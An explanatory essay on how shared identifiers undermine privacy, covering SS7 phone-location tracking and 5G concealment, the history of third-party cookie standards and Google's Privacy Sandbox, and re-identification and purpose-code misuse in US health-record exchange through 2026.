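A network must find a mobile phone before it can deliver a call to it. The phone's home operator therefore keeps an up-to-date record of which network, and which part of that network, is serving the phone. Other operators query this record when they have a call or text to deliver, so a Lisbon customer on holiday in Osaka still gets her texts. The reply effectively gives the phone's location, though sometimes only the region. Other routine messages can identify the antenna in use, which places the phone within about a kilometre in a city and within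 a hundred kilometres in open country.

Citizen Lab's *Bad Connection*, an April 2026 investigation by a research group at the University of Toronto, stresses that this problem comes from the design of SS7, not from a software bug. SS7 cannot verify who sent a message or whether someone altered it on the way, and it does not encrypt the contents. A home operator therefore cannot easily tell whether a message comes from a network with a text to deliver or from someone tracking the phone's owner. Leaving out these protections was reasonable in 1980, when the members were mostly national telephone monopolies and an engineer who doubted a message could phone the sender.

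### A trusted circle of a thousand

More than a thousand mobile operators now exchange such messages, and they are no longer the only companies on the network. Firms that look up numbers, send bulk texts or run the technical side of small mobile brands also connect to it and send queries for their own customers. Operators also lease out Global Titles, the addresses that SS7 uses to route messages. Telecom companies can sell and resell their access to the roaming network, and The Intercept (2023) describes how a surveillance firm can hide its identity behind a series of leases and subleases.

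A network whose members all trust each other becomes less secure with each new member. If each member independently has a 1% chance each year of renting its access to a spy or letting one break in, the chance that at least one of 20 members does so is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. With 1,000 members it is over 99.99%, and one is enough, because any member can query all the others. Members also have little reason to fix this. An operator that leases out an address collects the fee, while the person being tracked is usually another company's customer in another country. An operator that refused every unverified message would cut off its own customers from any partner that had not upgraded.

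Citizen Lab has measured attempts to locate phones, using logs from a company that runs firewalls for mobile operators. One group of attackers made more than 15,700 attempts after October 2022, nearly 10,000 of them over SS7 in 2023. These figures count attempts rather than successes, and they leave out any networks whose logs the researchers did not have. The researchers caution that an operator's address in the logs does not prove that the operator was involved. One address that had appeared in a 2023 Citizen Lab report sent over 1,700 further attacks between October 2023 and April 2025, so publicity evidently did not shut it down. The trade site Commsrisk notes that journalists have looked into links between the misuse of Global Titles and the 2022 murder of the Mexican journalist Fredid Román.

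Fourth-generation networks use a newer signalling protocol, Diameter, which supports both encryption and authentication between operators. The IETF published it in 2003, a decade before it adopted its policy on mass surveillance. Citizen Lab found that operators have largely left these protections unused and still trust one another as they did under SS7. An optional safeguard costs money to turn on and does little good until other operators turn it on too.

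### The encrypted subscriber identifier in 5G

3GPP, the body that writes mobile standards, repaired a related weakness in 5G. Every subscription has a permanent number, usually 15 digits long: three for the country, two or three for the operator and the rest for the subscriber. Older phones could send this number over the air unencrypted, so someone with a fake base station at a demonstration could list the subscriptions of everyone there.

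A 5G phone instead sends a concealed version of the number, as *The impact of quantum computing on real-world security* (2019) describes. The phone encrypts the subscriber's digits with the home operator's public key but leaves the country and operator digits readable, so the network it has reached can pass the message to the home operator. Only the home operator has the private key needed to recover the number. The phone uses a fresh temporary key each time, so two messages from the same phone do not look alike. The network then gives the phone a temporary identifier over an encrypted link.

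An eavesdropper still learns which operator the phone belongs to. In the operator's own country the phone may be one of millions, but the only customer of a small Icelandic operator in a Portuguese village will stand out. Some subscriptions use a name in place of the digits, and *Nori* (2021) explains that the encrypted name varies in length, so the length alone narrows down whose phone it could be.

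3GPP also left much to the operators. Its standard includes a "null-scheme" that returns the number unchanged. *Security and Protocol Exploit Analysis of the 5G Specifications* (2018) lists three cases in which phones use it: emergency calls without authentication, a home operator that chooses it, and a home operator that has not supplied a key. *5G Network Security Practices* (2024) reports that encryption was still not mandatory. *European 5G Security in the Wild* (2023) adds that only standalone 5G, which has a new core network as well as new antennas, supports concealment. Many phones that display "5G" are using new antennas attached to a 4G core, where the old rules still apply.

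Even where it works, concealment protects only against strangers with radio equipment, not against other members of the roaming network. Once the home operator has verified a phone, it gives the visited network the permanent number, and other networks can still request the phone's location. 3GPP designed separate protection for messages between 5G core networks, but most 5G roaming still runs over Diameter.

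### Regulators since 2025

The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, had a voluntary code of conduct for leasing Global Titles. *Global Titles and Mobile Network Security*, by the British communications regulator Ofcom (2025), found that the code had not prevented malicious messages and that British Global Titles were among their most persistent sources worldwide. Ofcom banned new leases on 22 April 2025. Existing leases had to end a year later, except for two uses that could continue until 22 October 2026. Most lessees were legitimate businesses, and they bore the cost of finding other arrangements.

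Few other regulators have gone as far. Telecompaper's *Swedish watchdog PTS says use of Global Title address protocol* reports that the Swedish regulator called the use of Global Titles "often uncontrolled". The United States has moved the other way. In January 2025, after Chinese hackers broke into several American phone companies, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that a 1994 wiretapping law required carriers to secure their networks. Under new leadership it withdrew the ruling, and its *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) explains that the commission had misread the law. Senator Ron Wyden has complained that the government sets no minimum cybersecurity standards for phone companies. His office's *Wyden Places Hold on Top Cybersecurity Nominee* says he blocked quick confirmation of an official to force the release of a 2022 government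 report on the networks' weaknesses.

The British ban closes one route into the network. Ofcom's *Guidance for number range holders to prevent misuse of Global Titles* acknowledges that malicious messages also came from addresses that nobody had leased. The ban does not cover other countries' numbers or prevent break-ins. *Enea identifies SilentAir spying on Asian mobile operators* (Daws, November 2026) reported that a group had compromised equipment inside Asian operators and intercepted selected customers' texts, including the login codes that banks and websites send. The finding comes from Enea, which sells security software to operators.

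## Web cookies and the standard that browsers ignored, 1994 to 2026

Telephone operators could leave Diameter's safeguards off without breaking any rule, but in 1997 the IETF required browsers to refuse, by default, the cookies that advertisers use to follow people from site to site. The leading browser makers ignored the requirement.

A cookie is a short piece of text that a website gives to a browser, which stores it and returns it on later visits. Netscape, whose Navigator soon became the dominant browser, introduced cookies in September 1994 at a customer's request. HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages, does not link one request to the next, so a shopping site could not easily keep track of what a shopper had put in her basket on an earlier page. Some sites stored the basket's contents in the page's address, but clicking "Back" could then remove items. *HTTP Cookies* (Kristol, 2001)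 gives the fullest history of what followed. David Kristol, an engineer at Bell Labs, led the work on a cookie standard and co-edited it, so he was hardly neutral, but he reports his opponents' arguments in detail.

### One browser on three sites

A website sets a cookie by adding a line such as "Set-Cookie: id=waldo" to its reply. The browser stores the value under the site's domain name and adds "Cookie: id=waldo" to later requests to that domain. It does not send the value anywhere else, so a newspaper's site cannot read a shop's cookies.

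Most pages, though, contain images, scripts or advertisements that the browser fetches from other companies' servers, and those servers can set cookies too, called third-party cookies. Suppose a newspaper, the Hill Street Fertility Clinic and a shoe shop have no dealings with one another but all show advertisements from the same company. When M. Lindqvist reads the newspaper, her browser fetches an advertisement, and the company sends it with a cookie containing the number 88412. When she opens the clinic's site, her browser fetches another of the company's advertisements and sends back the number, along with a header called Referer that identifies the page she is reading. The same thing happens at the shoe shop, and the company's log now looks like this.

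| Cookie | Page showing the advertisement | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 88412 | Newspaper, "What IVF costs" | Monday, 21:05 |
| 88412 | Hill Street Fertility Clinic, appointments | Monday, 21:20 |
| 88412 | Shoe shop, order confirmation | Monday, 21:45 |

The cookie number is a join key, and the company can use it without anyone else's files because its own servers wrote all three rows. The company does not yet know the reader's name, but the shoe shop does, and Kristol notes that a site can pass useful details to an advertiser in the web address from which the browser fetches the advertisement. One such message from the shop would let the company attach Lindqvist's name to the clinic visit as well.

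Advertisers could also use the number to limit how often one person saw the same advertisement, or to choose one that might interest her, which let them charge more for it. All of this worked with cookies as Netscape had specified them, although Netscape had designed them with shopping baskets in mind.

### The default of 1997

In December 1995 the IETF asked a small group, which grew to eight people, to recommend one way for websites to remember their visitors. The group considered Netscape's design and two more cautious proposals. In one, the browser would create its own session number and change it each time the user restarted the browser. In the other, Kristol's, the browser would return a value only to the server that had sent it. The group chose Netscape's design because browsers and websites already used it, and then began tightening it.

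Koen Holtman, a Dutch member of the group, worked out that third-party cookies could build profiles of people's reading, and persuaded the others that Europeans would object. The group was barely aware that advertising networks existed. DoubleClick, which became the best known of them, incorporated in January 1996, a month after the group began its work.

The group's answer was to restrict cookies in "unverifiable transactions", meaning requests whose destination the user cannot check beforehand, such as a request for an advertisement inside a page. In these, a browser was not to accept or return another domain's cookies. It could offer a setting that allowed them, but the setting had to be off by default. The rule came out in February 1997 in RFC 2109, *HTTP State Management Mechanism* (Kristol and Montulli, 1997), one of the numbered documents in which the IETF publishes its standards.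 Lou Montulli, one of the RFC's two editors, had written Netscape's original specification.

The advertising networks had not known that the IETF was writing a cookie standard, and they protested at once. Dwight Merriman of DoubleClick argued that turning third-party cookies off by default was the same as banning them, because 99% of people would never change the setting. Yaron Goland of Microsoft added that small websites that relied on advertising might close, making the web less diverse. Supporters of the rule replied that the networks could still show advertisements and would only be stopped from tracking the people who saw them. That is true, but it does not fully answer Goland, since an untargeted advertisement may earn a small site less.

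Merriman's number was about right. A study that Kristol cites found that users rejected fewer than 1% of cookies in over a billion page views. But if almost nobody changes a default, leaving third-party cookies on also makes the choice for almost everyone, most of whom do not know there was a choice.

When journalists asked Kristol whether anyone had misused third-party cookies, he said he knew of no case. In January 2000, DoubleClick's merger with Abacus Direct, which sold marketing databases, led to a federal investigation. DoubleClick had compiled profiles of 100,000 internet users without their knowledge and intended to sell them.

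### Why the rule had no force

Only browser makers could carry out the rule, and they had good commercial reasons not to. Netscape and Microsoft were giving their browsers away to win the market while selling server software to companies that ran websites. Those companies wanted targeted advertising, and Kristol thought the browser makers listened to them because they were the paying customers.

Technical trouble gave browser makers another reason to ignore the whole standard. RFC 2109 added new items to the line that sets a cookie, and Internet Explorer misread them. In one test, a server sent a cookie named "xx" and Internet Explorer returned "Max-Age=15552000", the cookie's lifetime in seconds. The IETF had to put the new items in separate headers. Websites had no reason to send these headers until browsers understood them, and browser makers had no reason to support them until websites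 sent them. Browsers could still refuse third-party cookies in the old format, and Netscape soon offered a setting to do so but left it off by default.

The IETF had no test for browsers' default settings and no penalty for getting them wrong. To advance a standard, it asks for at least two independently written programs that can communicate with each other. A browser that accepted third-party cookies could communicate with every website, so ignoring the rule broke nothing that a user or an engineer would notice. One program that did implement RFC 2109 was Lynx, a text-only browser with little reason to support banner advertising.

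In October 2000, five and a half years after the first discussions, the IETF published a revised standard, RFC 2965, with much the same privacy rule. The major browser makers largely ignored it. In April 2011 the IETF replaced it with RFC 6265, *HTTP State Management Mechanism* (Barth, 2011), which described cookies as browsers and websites actually used them. It warned of the privacy problem with third-party cookies but endorsed no policy and left browser makers free to experiment. This made the standard accurate, which RFC 2109 had never been, but it no longer set a default for third-party cookies.

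### Two attempts to ask websites

Two other standards relied on websites to cooperate. The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), which the W3C began in 1997, gave websites a standard set of multiple-choice answers for describing their privacy policies, so that a browser could compare them with the user's preferences. Microsoft built P3P into Internet Explorer in 2001, and by default the browser refused third-party cookies that came without an acceptable policy. But the browser could not check whether a policy was true. Google sent a line of text stating that the text was not a P3P policy, and Internet Explorer accepted Google's cookies.

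Do Not Track was a simpler signal that browsers could add to each request from about 2011, asking the website not to track the user. When Microsoft turned it on by default in 2012, the American advertising industry's self-regulatory body announced that its members did not have to honour a signal chosen by a browser maker. The W3C closed its working group in 2019 without finishing the standard. Chrome still offers the setting, and websites may still ignore it, according to InternetUA's *У Chrome можна вимкнути активність у вебі та блокувати сторонні cookie* (2026), a Ukrainian guide to the browser's privacy options.

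### Safari and Firefox change the default

Apple's Safari had refused some third-party cookies by default since its early versions. In 2017 Apple added Intelligent Tracking Prevention, a set of restrictions that it tightened as trackers found ways round them, and in March 2020 it blocked all third-party cookies. *Full Third-Party Cookie Blocking and More*, the announcement from the team that builds Safari's engine, WebKit, says the change was smaller than it sounds because Safari was already blocking most third-party cookies. Apple also let embedded services, such as a video player that needs to know who is logged in, request access to their cookies.

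Firefox began blocking cookies from a list of known trackers by default in 2019. It then added partitioning, as an option in 2021 and for all users in 2022. Partitioning stores each cookie under both the company that set it and the site the user was visiting. The advertising company can still recognise Lindqvist's browser each time she returns to the newspaper, but on the clinic's site the browser doesn't send the cookie set at the newspaper, so the company assigns it a new number. Austria's sector-by-sector identifiers work on the same principle.

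Chrome can also partition cookies, but only when the company setting the cookie adds the word "Partitioned" to the line that sets it (Rijo 2026, *Explaining CHIPS*). Grib, Verna and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox*, compared Chrome's default with Firefox's, using a program that visited the 10,000 most popular websites and clicked "Accept" on consent banners wherever it could find the button. In Chrome, third parties set ordinary, unpartitioned cookies on about 70% of the sites and partitioned ones on about 40%. In Firefox, every third-party cookie was partitioned. Voluntary partitioning has therefore become common in Chrome but has not replaced ordinary cookies.

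These figures count cookies, but trackers can also recognise a browser by its fingerprint, the combination of settings and features that sets it apart, or by the email address its user types in. Benjamin Franz, a participant in the IETF debate, predicted this in 1996 while arguing over a related rule. He said that if the standard closed the visible ways of sharing cookies, websites would turn to hidden ones and users would feel safer than they were. The substitutes for cookies are less reliable, though, and Apple has kept adding restrictions against them.

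Neither Apple nor Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had a large business placing advertisements on other companies' websites when it changed its default. Google did.

### Google's long retreat

Google announced its Privacy Sandbox in 2019 and soon afterwards promised to remove third-party cookies from Chrome, the most widely used browser, within two years. The Sandbox was a set of replacements for these cookies that moved ad targeting into the browser. With the Topics API, Chrome would work out a person's broad interests from recent browsing and tell advertisers a few of them, sometimes substituting a random one, without revealing which sites the person had visited. Protected Audience ran an auction inside the browser to choose an advertisement for something the user had looked at before. Researchers cited by Grib and colleagues found that advertisers could recognise individuals by collecting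 their Topics over time.

Rival advertising companies worried instead about competition, because they depended on third-party cookies while Google could still track people without them. Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, thought that Google would probably abuse its dominant position in carrying out the plan unless somebody supervised it. In February 2022 the regulator accepted legally binding commitments from Google (CMA, 2025). Google had to consult other companies, involve the competition and data protection regulators in the design, avoid favouring its own advertising business, and limit its own use of data once the cookies were gone.

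Google repeatedly postponed removing third-party cookies from Chrome. Fortune (2024) reports that in mid-2022 Google moved the date to the second half of 2024, so that everyone could test the new tools, and then to early 2025, subject to the regulator's approval. In July 2024 Google gave up on removal and proposed to ask each Chrome user whether to keep the cookies. On 22 April 2025 it dropped that proposal too. In *Next steps for Privacy Sandbox and tracking protections in Chrome* (2025), Anthony Chavez, the Google vice-president in charge of the project, cited the "divergent perspectives" of publishers, developers, regulators and the advertising industry, and changes in technology and regulation since 2019.

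The regulator's scrutiny slowed the removal of third-party cookies, and no authority had comparable power to make Google go ahead. But the commitments did not forbid Google to remove the cookies, and the regulator had good reason for concern. Outside companies had tested the Sandbox tools, and the regulator concluded from the results that publishers would earn materially less from the tools, as they then stood, than from third-party cookies. That lends some support to what Goland had said about small websites. Google's own advertising business also gained from leaving the cookies in place. The published record does not show how much each of these factors influenced the decision.

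Six months later Google abandoned most of the Sandbox. *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies* (Chavez, 2025) cited low adoption and listed for retirement Topics, Protected Audience, IP Protection, which would have hidden users' network addresses from trackers, and several others. Google kept partitioned cookies and a tool for logging in through another company's account. On the same day the regulator released Google from its commitments, because the conduct that had worried it was no longer going to happen. All fifteen respondents to its consultation had opposed the release, partly because Google might change its mind again.

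The Sandbox had stalled for much the same reason as the IETF's new cookie headers. Advertisers had little incentive to switch while the old cookies still worked. Grib and colleagues found that only 50 of 265 organisations enrolled to use the restricted tools called any Sandbox tool in the first week of their study, in June 2025, and 41 did in January 2026. In *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*, a proposal to delete Topics, the Chrome engineer Xiao (2025) predicted that use of Topics would decline because third-party cookies remained available. Its use fell from about 13% of page loads in November 2025 to 4.9% in June 2026, when the engineers proposed switching it off in Chrome 150 and deleting its code in Chrome 152.

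In late 2026 Chrome still accepts third-party cookies by default, except in Incognito mode, though users can block them in the settings. These cookies supply identifiers for many of the auctions in which advertisers bid to reach a particular person. The IETF is revising its cookie standard again. Van Kesteren and Hofmann (2026), who edit the July draft, *Cookies*, work for Apple and Google, whose browsers have opposite defaults for third-party cookies.

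## Health records: standard fields and nationwide exchange, 1996 to 2026

Hospitals, insurers and election offices all record people's birth dates, sexes and postcodes, mostly in the same form, and people can't delete a birth date as they can a cookie. In 1997 a graduate student used those three fields to find a governor's hospital record in a file without names.

### The governor's hospital record

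In the 1990s the Massachusetts Group Insurance Commission, which buys health insurance for state employees, gave researchers a file on about 135,000 employees and their relatives. The file omitted names and addresses but included diagnoses, procedures and medication, along with each patient's postcode, birth date and sex. Latanya Sweeney, then studying computer science at MIT, paid $20 for the voter list of Cambridge, where Governor William Weld lived. The list also gave each voter's postcode, birth date and sex, next to their name. Sweeney recounts in *k-Anonymity* (2002) that six voters shared Weld's birth date, three of them were men, and only one of the three lived in his postcode.

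Many other voters were as easy to find as Weld. Of the 54,805 voters on the list, 12% had a unique birth date. Birth date and sex singled out 29%, birth date and five-digit postcode 69%, and birth date and nine-digit postcode 97%. In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (2000), Sweeney estimated from 1990 census tables that five-digit postcode, birth date and sex probably singled out 87% of Americans, or 216 million of 248 million.

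In *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* (2006), the computer scientist Philippe Golle got 63% from the 2000 census. He got 61% from the 1990 census, so population growth does not explain why Sweeney's figure was higher. He could not trace the cause because Sweeney had published too little about her method. Golle's 63% is the safer figure to use.

### Counting the cells

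A short calculation shows why the answer is in this range. Suppose a postcode has 25,000 residents whose birth dates are spread evenly over 78 years. There are 78 × 365 × 2 = 56,940 possible combinations of birth date and sex. On average, a resident shares their combination with 24,999 ÷ 56,940, or about 0.44, other people. The chance that they share it with nobody is (1 − 1/56,940)^24,999, which is very close to e^−0.44, or 64%.

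| Residents in the postcode | Others expected in a person's cell | Chance of being unique |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.09 | 92% |
| 25,000 | 0.44 | 64% |
| 60,000 | 1.05 | 35% |

The calculation assumes that each resident is equally likely to fall in any cell, independently of the others, and that nobody is older than 78. It also ignores leap days. Residents of real towns are spread less evenly across the cells, so fewer of them are unique on average. If 10,000 of the 25,000 residents were students born in the same four years, they would share 2,920 cells, and only about 3% of them would be unique. The match with Golle's national figure is partly luck, both because of this unevenness and because American postcodes range from a few hundred people to more than 100,000.

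Identifying someone who is unique in a postcode still requires a second file with names in it. Daniel Barth-Jones, an epidemiologist, made this point in *The "Re-Identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* (2012). Cambridge had nearly 100,000 people, and the voter list covered little more than half of them. An unregistered man could have shared Weld's birth date and postcode, and Sweeney could not have ruled him out from the list. In the evenly spread postcode above, if half the residents were missing from the list, the chance that at least one of them shared a given person's cell would be about 20%. Barth-Jones argued that the match was convincing only because Weld had collapsed at a graduation ceremony in May 1996 and newspapers had reported his hospital stay.

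The objection is sound, and it matters for anyone who cites the Weld case as proof that people can be identified in all such files. It is less reassuring to patients, because an employer or a blackmailer may be satisfied with a guess that is right four times in five.

### The fields HIPAA removes

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) of 1996 led to federal privacy rules for hospitals, doctors and insurers. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) cited Sweeney's 97% figure when it issued them in 2000. Under the rules, a hospital may release records without the patients' permission if it first removes 18 kinds of identifier and knows of no way to identify people from the rest. The list includes names, telephone numbers, Social Security numbers and record numbers. The hospital may also release records if a qualified expert certifies that the risk of identification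 is very small.

The list covers all three of Sweeney's fields. The hospital can keep sex, but it must cut the birth date to a year and the postcode to its first three digits, and it must remove those digits too if 20,000 or fewer people live in the area they cover. In the smallest area allowed, with about 20,000 people, 78 birth years and two sexes make 156 groups, averaging 128 people each. The anonymity set grows from about one person to more than a hundred, and the file is still useful for studying, for example, asthma by age and region.

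In *Harder Than You Think* (2011), Peter Kwok and Deborah Lafky tested the rule on about 15,000 records. They found 216 that were unique on the remaining fields, matched 28 of those to a commercial marketing file, and confirmed that two of the matches were right.

HIPAA does not bind everyone who holds hospital data, though. Washington State sold a file of hospital stays for $50. In *Matching Known Patients to Health Records in Washington State Data* (2013), Sweeney compared the file with 81 newspaper stories about accidents and illnesses and matched 35 people to a single record each. The state then restricted access to the data. A fixed list of fields also can't cover every possible join key. Sweeney used dates and places from the news stories, and language models can now match people from free text that contains none of the listed fields.

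### The patient number Congress would not fund

HIPAA also required HHS to adopt standard identifiers for providers, employers, insurers and patients. Doctors and hospitals received the National Provider Identifier. When HHS began consulting on a patient number in 1998, the public objected, and Congress barred the department from spending money to adopt one unless new legislation approved it. Congress has renewed the ban for more than 25 years. In 2019 the House voted 246 to 178 to drop it, but the Senate kept it.

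Opponents feared that a government could use one number to assemble a person's whole medical history, and the spread of the Social Security number gave them good reason to think that a patient number would spread too. But the ban leads to mismatched records. The public hospital system of Harris County, Texas, once counted 2,488 patients named Maria Garcia, 231 of whom shared a birth date with another Maria Garcia. A doctor who opens the wrong file may miss an allergy. Hillestad and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, in *Identity Crisis* (2008), estimated that matching on ordinary fields missed about 8% of the records it should have found. They put the one-time cost of a patient number at $1.5 billion to $11.1 billion.

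Despite the ban, hospitals still join records by matching name, birth date, sex and address, so they have to send those fields whenever they ask one another about a patient.

### FHIR and the two networks

American record systems increasingly exchange data in a format called FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), which the standards organisation Health Level Seven published in draft in 2014. FHIR breaks a medical record into small units called resources, with separate ones for the patient and for each diagnosis, prescription or test result. Each resource has named fields, and a program fetches it with the same kind of request a browser uses to fetch a web page.

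To find M. Lindqvist, a program sends a hospital's server her surname, birth date and sex. The server returns her patient resource, which includes the hospital's own number for her. The program then uses that number to request her diagnoses and then her medication. A 2020 federal rule requires certified record software to offer a FHIR interface, so a developer can write one program that reads records from most American hospitals, if each hospital grants it access.

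Two national networks set rules for access to health records, so that each pair of hospitals does not need its own contract. Private organisations created one, Carequality. Congress called for the other, the Trusted Exchange Framework and Common Agreement (TEFCA), in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, and it began operating in December 2023. Companies called implementers connect hospitals, clinics and other firms to Carequality, and Qualified Health Information Networks do the same for TEFCA. Both frameworks rely on these companies to check that requests are legitimate, according to the law firm King & Spalding. Because the companies compete for customers, they have a commercial reason not to check too closely.

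TEFCA had carried about 10 million records by January 2025. By February 2026 it had carried more than 474 million, across more than 70,000 sites, according to *Trusted Exchange Framework and Common Agreement (TEFCA) Update* (2026) from HHS's health technology office, then called ASTP/ONC and now ONC. In June HHS announced that the total had passed one billion. Many of these transfers presumably spared a patient a repeated test or let an emergency doctor see what drugs an unconscious person was taking.

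### What a request contains

Every TEFCA request must include a purpose code, a field in which the requester states why it wants the data. The codes cover treatment, payment, public health, government benefits and patients' access to their own records, among others. In the simplified request below, a telephone clinic that M. Lindqvist may never have heard of asks for her records.

| Part of the request | Contents | What the hospital can check it against |
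|---|---|---|
| Patient | Name, birth date, sex, address | Its own patient file |
| Requester | National Provider Identifier | The network's directory |
| Period | January 2020 to today | Nothing to check |
| Purpose | T-TRTMNT | The requester's word |

Two of the codes mean treatment. A hospital may ignore a request marked T-TREAT, but with few exceptions it must answer one marked T-TRTMNT. The Sequoia Project, a non-profit organisation, runs TEFCA day to day. *Exchange Purpose (XP) Implementation* (2026), part of its rulebook, acknowledges that a compulsory response gives the requester "broad, automated access" to patient records. According to the HIPAA Journal, once a network has admitted a firm, the firm needs only basic details, such as a patient's name and address, to obtain records.

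Software can read the purpose code but cannot tell whether it is true, and the privacy policies that websites once wrote for Internet Explorer had the same weakness. A server would also have to trust an AI agent that gave a reason for wanting a file. The code still has some value because it turns a vague misuse into a specific false statement, which a network can punish and a court can treat as fraud.

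### Epic's complaint against Particle Health

In March 2024 Epic, the largest American supplier of hospital record software, filed a complaint with Carequality against Particle Health, a start-up that connected smaller firms to the network. Epic claimed that Particle and its customers had taken more than 7 million records from Epic's hospitals and shared back 100,000, and that some of those customers were not treating patients. Carequality (2024) ruled on three of the customers.

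The evidence against one customer was a video of a sales meeting. The firm was demonstrating a way to screen people for possible legal claims, and it requested the records of a potential customer of its own who was not seeking treatment. Because the reply came so quickly, Carequality's steering committee assumed that the request had gone through the network labelled as treatment. Another customer admitted that its requests had not been for treatment. It said that the patients had all signed authorisations and wanted their records so they could discuss treatment with their own doctors. Many people would support that purpose, even though the treatment code was false.

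In the remaining, harder case, the customer had requested records for every patient on the lists of doctors in a programme that another organisation ran. HHS once wrote that treatment is done for a single patient, not a population. But doctors commonly request records for their whole list and call it treatment, and the committee admitted that the line had become unclear. It decided that the earlier requests might not have been treatment, but future ones could be if the doctors chose what triggered a request and could opt out.

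Carequality barred the first two firms for 12 months and put Particle under six months of extra supervision. It rejected Epic's claim that Particle had disguised who was asking for records, and concluded that Particle had investigated its customers before admitting them. One customer had supplied a lawyer's memorandum about its medical reviews, and the other's chief executive had promised in writing to request records only for treatment. Such checks depend on firms submitting honest paperwork.

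The ban also covered any successor to the barred firms and any company that their owners owned or ran. Healthcare Dive identifies one of the two barred firms as Integritort. Epic later alleged in a complaint that Mammoth, a company co-founded by Integritort's former chief executive, began pulling records through a different intermediary in the same month that Carequality barred Integritort. If that is true, either nobody applied the ban to Mammoth or he was not one of the barred firms' owners.

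### Epic v. Health Gorilla

The other intermediary was Health Gorilla, which connects firms to both networks. Epic, three health systems and OCHIN, a health technology provider, sued it and several of its customers in federal court in California on 13 January 2026. The Sequoia Project's *Epic Systems Corporation v. Health Gorilla* lists claims including fraud, breach of contract and violations of the federal anti-hacking law. Epic says the customers obtained nearly 300,000 patient records by claiming to treat the patients, then marketed the records to lawyers looking for people to join mass lawsuits.

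TechTarget's *Epic v. Health Gorilla* reports that one customer, RavillaMed, allegedly took more than 17,000 records from Epic's hospitals in August 2025 and another 10,000 in October, and sent far fewer back. Epic also accuses the defendants of using shell companies and sham provider numbers, and of putting medically useless documents into the networks to appear to be treating patients. If so, the defendants had learned that the networks watch for members who take records without contributing any.

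GuardDog Telehealth, one of the defendants, agreed to a judgment in March 2026 in which it stated that it had meant to offer care to chronically ill patients but had never done so. It had instead requested medical records, summarised them and given them to law firms, and it said it believed that Health Gorilla knew this. OPEN MINDS's *GuardDog Telehealth Judgment & Permanent Injunction Bar Access To TEFCA, Carequality* describes the court's order of 20 March, which bars GuardDog from both networks and requires it to delete the records. But GuardDog and Health Gorilla then issued a joint press release in which GuardDog's co-owner said that the services had been for treatment and that the patients had authorised the requests. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and the admission carries more weight because GuardDog made it to a court.

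Health Gorilla denies wrongdoing. It says it suspended the connections as soon as it learned of Epic's concerns, that GuardDog described its work as treatment in 21 recorded meetings, and that Epic is using a dispute about network rules to hurt a competitor. In February it asked the court to dismiss the case. *Health Gorilla files motion to dismiss lawsuit filed by Epic, health systems*, in Becker's Hospital Review, quotes an Epic spokesperson as saying that the motion relied on a "lack of actual knowledge" of wrongdoing. That may be a good legal defence, but the lack of knowledge also reflects how the networks were set up, which let intermediaries ask few questions.

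In June, Epic dropped its claims against another defendant, SelfRx, which it had accused of retrieving more than 100,000 records. SelfRx said it did not know who had taken them (Olsen, 2026, *Epic dismisses claims against SelfRx in medical record misuse lawsuit*). So a network's records may show which account made a request but not who was behind it.

Patients have sued too. On 7 August the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation sent nine proposed class actions to one federal judge in southern Florida. The panel wrote in its *Transfer Order* (2026) that it intended to add Epic's case. Some of the patients are suing Epic and their own hospitals as well as Health Gorilla, arguing that these organizations should have protected the records. According to the panel, the unsettled questions include whether and when Health Gorilla knew what its customers intended.

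### Vetting and enforcement in 2026

TEFCA had already begun vetting firms that wanted to use T-TRTMNT, the code that compels a response. Stricter rules took effect on 3 August 2026. A provider may now use the code only in connection with a documented clinical event for that patient, such as an appointment, a referral or a prescription. It may not send requests for many patients in rapid succession unless each has such an event, and it may not use the code to prepare research. A health insurer cannot make these requests on a doctor's behalf.

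The Sequoia Project's *Exchange Purpose (XP) Vetting Process* (2026) describes how a new firm joins the exchange. The network that sponsors the firm must submit evidence that the firm is a health care provider, such as an insurance claim from the past 90 days. The other networks then have at least five business days to object. If the sponsor disputes an objection, the networks vote, and if the vote is not unanimous, the sponsor can ask ONC to decide. Until the end of 2026, the sponsor can instead submit a listing in a government directory as evidence, but the other networks then have 40 business days to object.

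A recent claim is harder to fake than a website, and the rule would probably keep out a company with no patients. It would do less to stop a company that treats some patients and also sells other people's records. An electronic inquiry about whether one patient has insurance also counts as evidence. Under the same rules, the networks will typically reject an objection based on a firm's secondary use of the data it obtains. The vetting establishes only that the firm is a provider, so preventing misuse depends on the limits on individual requests. The clinical event that justifies a request is recorded in the requester's own files, so somebody has to audit them.

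ONC has hired an outside auditor, Alliance Global Tech. Healthcare Dive puts the contract at $1.3 million, about a tenth of a cent for each record the network has carried. Maitland (2026), in *TEFCA Expansion Signals Heightened Federal Scrutiny of Health Information Sharing*, notes that the company has little background in health technology, which some people in the industry criticised and others welcomed as a sign of neutrality. More than 75 health systems had signed a letter demanding independent vetting and fraud monitoring. HHS says it will refer suspected fraud to the Justice Department.

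In January, Carequality began using a separate process for disputes over whether a firm is really providing treatment (Carequality, 2026). In the spring it adopted a Restricted Participant List, and implementers must now monitor and report inappropriate behaviour, according to Carequality's *Mid-Year Update* (2026). It is too early to tell whether these changes have reduced false claims, and neither network has published counts of such claims from before or after the changes.

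### Privacy as a reason to withhold records

Epic sells the software that holds the records, and it competes with companies that want to extract them. One of these, Particle Health, sued Epic under antitrust law, alleging that it had cut off Particle's customers to protect its own business and had used privacy concerns as a pretext. *Epic Systems Will Face Part of Health-Records Antitrust Suit* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reported that a federal judge, Naomi Reice Buchwald, allowed the monopolisation claims to proceed in September 2025 and dismissed several others. PYMNTS quotes her description of Epic's alleged conduct as "sufficiently anticompetitive". A judge takes the allegations as true at that stage, so the decision means only that the alleged conduct would break the law if Particle could prove it. Epic rejects the allegations.

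Texas made a similar accusation in December 2025, when its attorney general sued Epic, alleging that it monopolised the market for electronic records and restricted parents' access to their children's data (Landi, 2025, *Texas AG's lawsuit alleges Epic monopolizes EHR market*). Hospitals can have the same motive on a smaller scale, because a patient whose records are stuck in one system is less likely to go elsewhere.

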